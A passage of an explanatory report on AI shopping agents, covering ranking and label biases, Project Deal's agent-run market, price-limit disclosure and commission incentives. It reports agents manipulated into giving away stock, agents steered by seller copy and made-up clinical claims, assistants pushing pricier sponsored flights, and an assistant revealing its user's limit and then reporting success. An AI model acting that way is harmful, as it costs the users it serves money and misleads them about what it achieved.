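| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position also affected the agents' choices. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini, the seller could raise the price by 17%. An advertisement can therefore be worth buying despite the penalty for its label, because it puts the product near the top.

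Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Also telling it to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, so users can correct some of these tendencies by stating what they care about.

The researchers then had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's average market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Sellers can repeat such trials cheaply until they find wording that works.

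An updated version of the study found that agents had improved on simple tasks with one clearly best product. A product's position still strongly affected agents' choices, but the effect differed between providers and model versions, and an update could drastically change which products agents bought. A user whose assistant switches to a new model may start getting a different brand of toothpaste without changing anything themselves.

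Other research suggests that sellers have less influence than these results imply. In *Research* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026), Sabbah and Acar tested eight common promotional tactics on four models and found that only product ratings worked consistently. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that authoritative language, including made-up clinical evidence, could make a model prefer a lesser-known brand, an effect worth about 0.17 rating points. When every seller used such language, the models went back to recommending the best-known brand. So each seller has a reason to exaggerate, even though none gains once they all do, and shoppers have to sort through more false claims.

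Buyers can influence sellers' agents as well. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded an agent that ran a small shop in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each spent under ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what prices. Each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded for a week in a chat channel, without asking them to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

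Because the interviews were short, the agents had to guess much of what people wanted. One agent judged an employee's taste well but bought him a snowboard he didn't need, since it was identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals nobody carried out. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

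People whose agent was Opus made about two more deals on average than those whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices.

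The participants with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They gave its deals an average fairness rating of 4.06, compared with 4.05 for Opus, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant a fair deal and each end meant one side had lost out. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, bad deals on either side could have cancelled out in these averages. Satisfaction scores avoid this problem, and they were only slightly higher with Opus, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

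Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for the better agent, and a couple of dollars may not have mattered much to people spending money they had been given. But the survey showed participants their results from all four markets, whereas an ordinary user who sees only a $65 bike has no way of knowing about the $38 one.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model gets better results. But in Visa's test, the five most expensive agents also did better, succeeding 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the five cheapest. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). If paying customers get the stronger bargaining model, people who can't afford a subscription may pay more for what they buy.

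### An assistant that reveals the price limit

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy a used bicycle for no more than $150, and the seller would accept anything from $90. Any price in between suits both, and the negotiation determines how they split the $60 difference. If neither agent knows the other side's limit and they settle in the middle, the user pays $120.

Now suppose the assistant opens with "My user can pay up to $150." The seller's agent asks for $150, and the assistant accepts after checking that its instructions allow that price. The user pays $30 more than in the first case and gets a message saying the assistant found a bicycle within budget. An approval gate might not help, because the user would see a price they had already agreed to.

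The user gave a maximum price but didn't state the obvious wish to pay as little as possible, and the assistant treated the maximum as an acceptable price.

Something similar happened in Project Deal. An agent acting for an employee called Rowan publicly asked for a bike and said it had "up to $100" to spend, which was Rowan's entire budget. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they agreed on $65. In another market, Haiku sold the same folding bike for $38. Nobody can tell how much the disclosure cost Rowan, because the seller's agent ran on a different model in each market and every participant started with the same budget.

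An assistant's maker could keep the limit in the payment software, where the model can't see it, and give the model a lower target such as $110. The model then couldn't disclose the limit, but the seller could still work it out from the assistant's behaviour. If the software rejects $200, $175 and $160 but accepts $150, the seller has found the limit. To prevent this, the assistant would sometimes have to refuse a price its user would have accepted, and risk losing the bicycle.

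### Commissions and advertising

The customers in Microsoft's simulated market lost money only through their agents' mistakes, because the agents had no other interests to serve. Real assistants belong to companies that need to earn money from them. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta would keep a large amount of Muse use free and expected to profit over time from "a small fee from transactions" (Reece, 2026, *Muse’s mission*). On an earnings call on 21 October, he said that businesses would pay the fee when Muse helped them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said that Muse contains no advertising and that Meta has no plans to add any. 李 reports in *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路* that Meta hasn't disclosed the commission rate, which merchants will pay it or when it will start. Instinct also plans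 to charge merchants a commission.

Reece argues that a fee is in some ways better than advertising, because companies funded by advertising try to keep people's attention for as long as possible. A company paid by commission earns money when the user gets something done, but its interests still differ from the user's. With a 3% commission, it would earn $1.20 from a $40 kettle, $2.40 from an $80 one, and nothing if the assistant explained how to repair the old kettle. Unequal rates would also give the company a reason to prefer certain shops, and shops that paid no commission might not appear at all. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, warns that a successful assistant ends up standing between its user and everything they buy.

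There is no evidence that Muse or Instinct favours merchants who pay, but a company could easily make an assistant do so by adding a sentence to its instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants whose instructions mildly favoured a sponsored airline. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. Fifteen of the models recommended it more than half the time, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026).

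In the mock shop, by contrast, the "Sponsored" label put agents off. The difference is probably due to where the sponsorship appears. A label on a web page is information about a product, while the assistant's instructions come from the company that runs it, and developers train models to follow those instructions. An assistant could therefore be sceptical of a shop's advertisements and still promote its own maker's partners.

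Users can't rely on how confident an assistant's product advice sounds. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of its product recommendations and Gemini in 7%. When the researchers repeated a question, the system switched between calling a product "best" and not doing so in 27% to 40% of cases.

Users may get much better recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open models and two older ones from OpenAI. With that request, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell from 53.0% to zero. The table presumably makes the price difference hard to ignore. It helps only if it includes the cheaper flight, which a company could leave out.

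A chatbot gives the user a table of flights to choose from, but an assistant that books flights itself may show only the one it chose. When it asks the user to approve the booking, it could also list two alternatives, with their prices and the commission on each. The list would take a few seconds to read and would help the user notice a doubtful choice.

### Whether agents do better than their users

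Defenders of shopping agents reply that the agents need only do better than the person who would otherwise be shopping. Plenty of people dislike haggling, choose the first product on the page or forget to ask for a refund. An assistant can message ten sellers at midnight and make low offers that a person might be embarrassed to make. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service, but they were employees of an AI company who had volunteered for the trial, so they were likely to be enthusiastic.

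There is less evidence on whether agents save users money. In September Wang challenged users to save $1,000 with Muse. Dina (2026) reports in *Meta's AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000* that many of the replies came from Meta's own staff and that nobody independently checked the savings. The experiments don't answer the question because they compared agents against simple rules or one another, never against people doing their own shopping. Allouah and colleagues point out that human shoppers also favour products near the top of a page and those with a shop's endorsement. An agent with the same biases might therefore choose no worse than its user would.

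Bargaining is also a doubtful source of savings once both sides use agents. Whatever the buyer saves, the seller loses, and one side's advantage shrinks when the other gets an equally good agent. Shops can afford very good agents. Agents create new value when they find a match that neither side would have found alone, such as a buyer for a jigsaw that has sat in a cupboard for years. Project Deal's 186 trades probably included many such matches.

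The strongest argument for these agents is that they save time. Someone who would otherwise spend three hours comparing washing machines might be glad to let an agent buy one, even if they pay $15 more. That is a reasonable choice if the user knows they are making it, and an agent could help by reporting how many sellers it contacted and whether it accepted the first offer.
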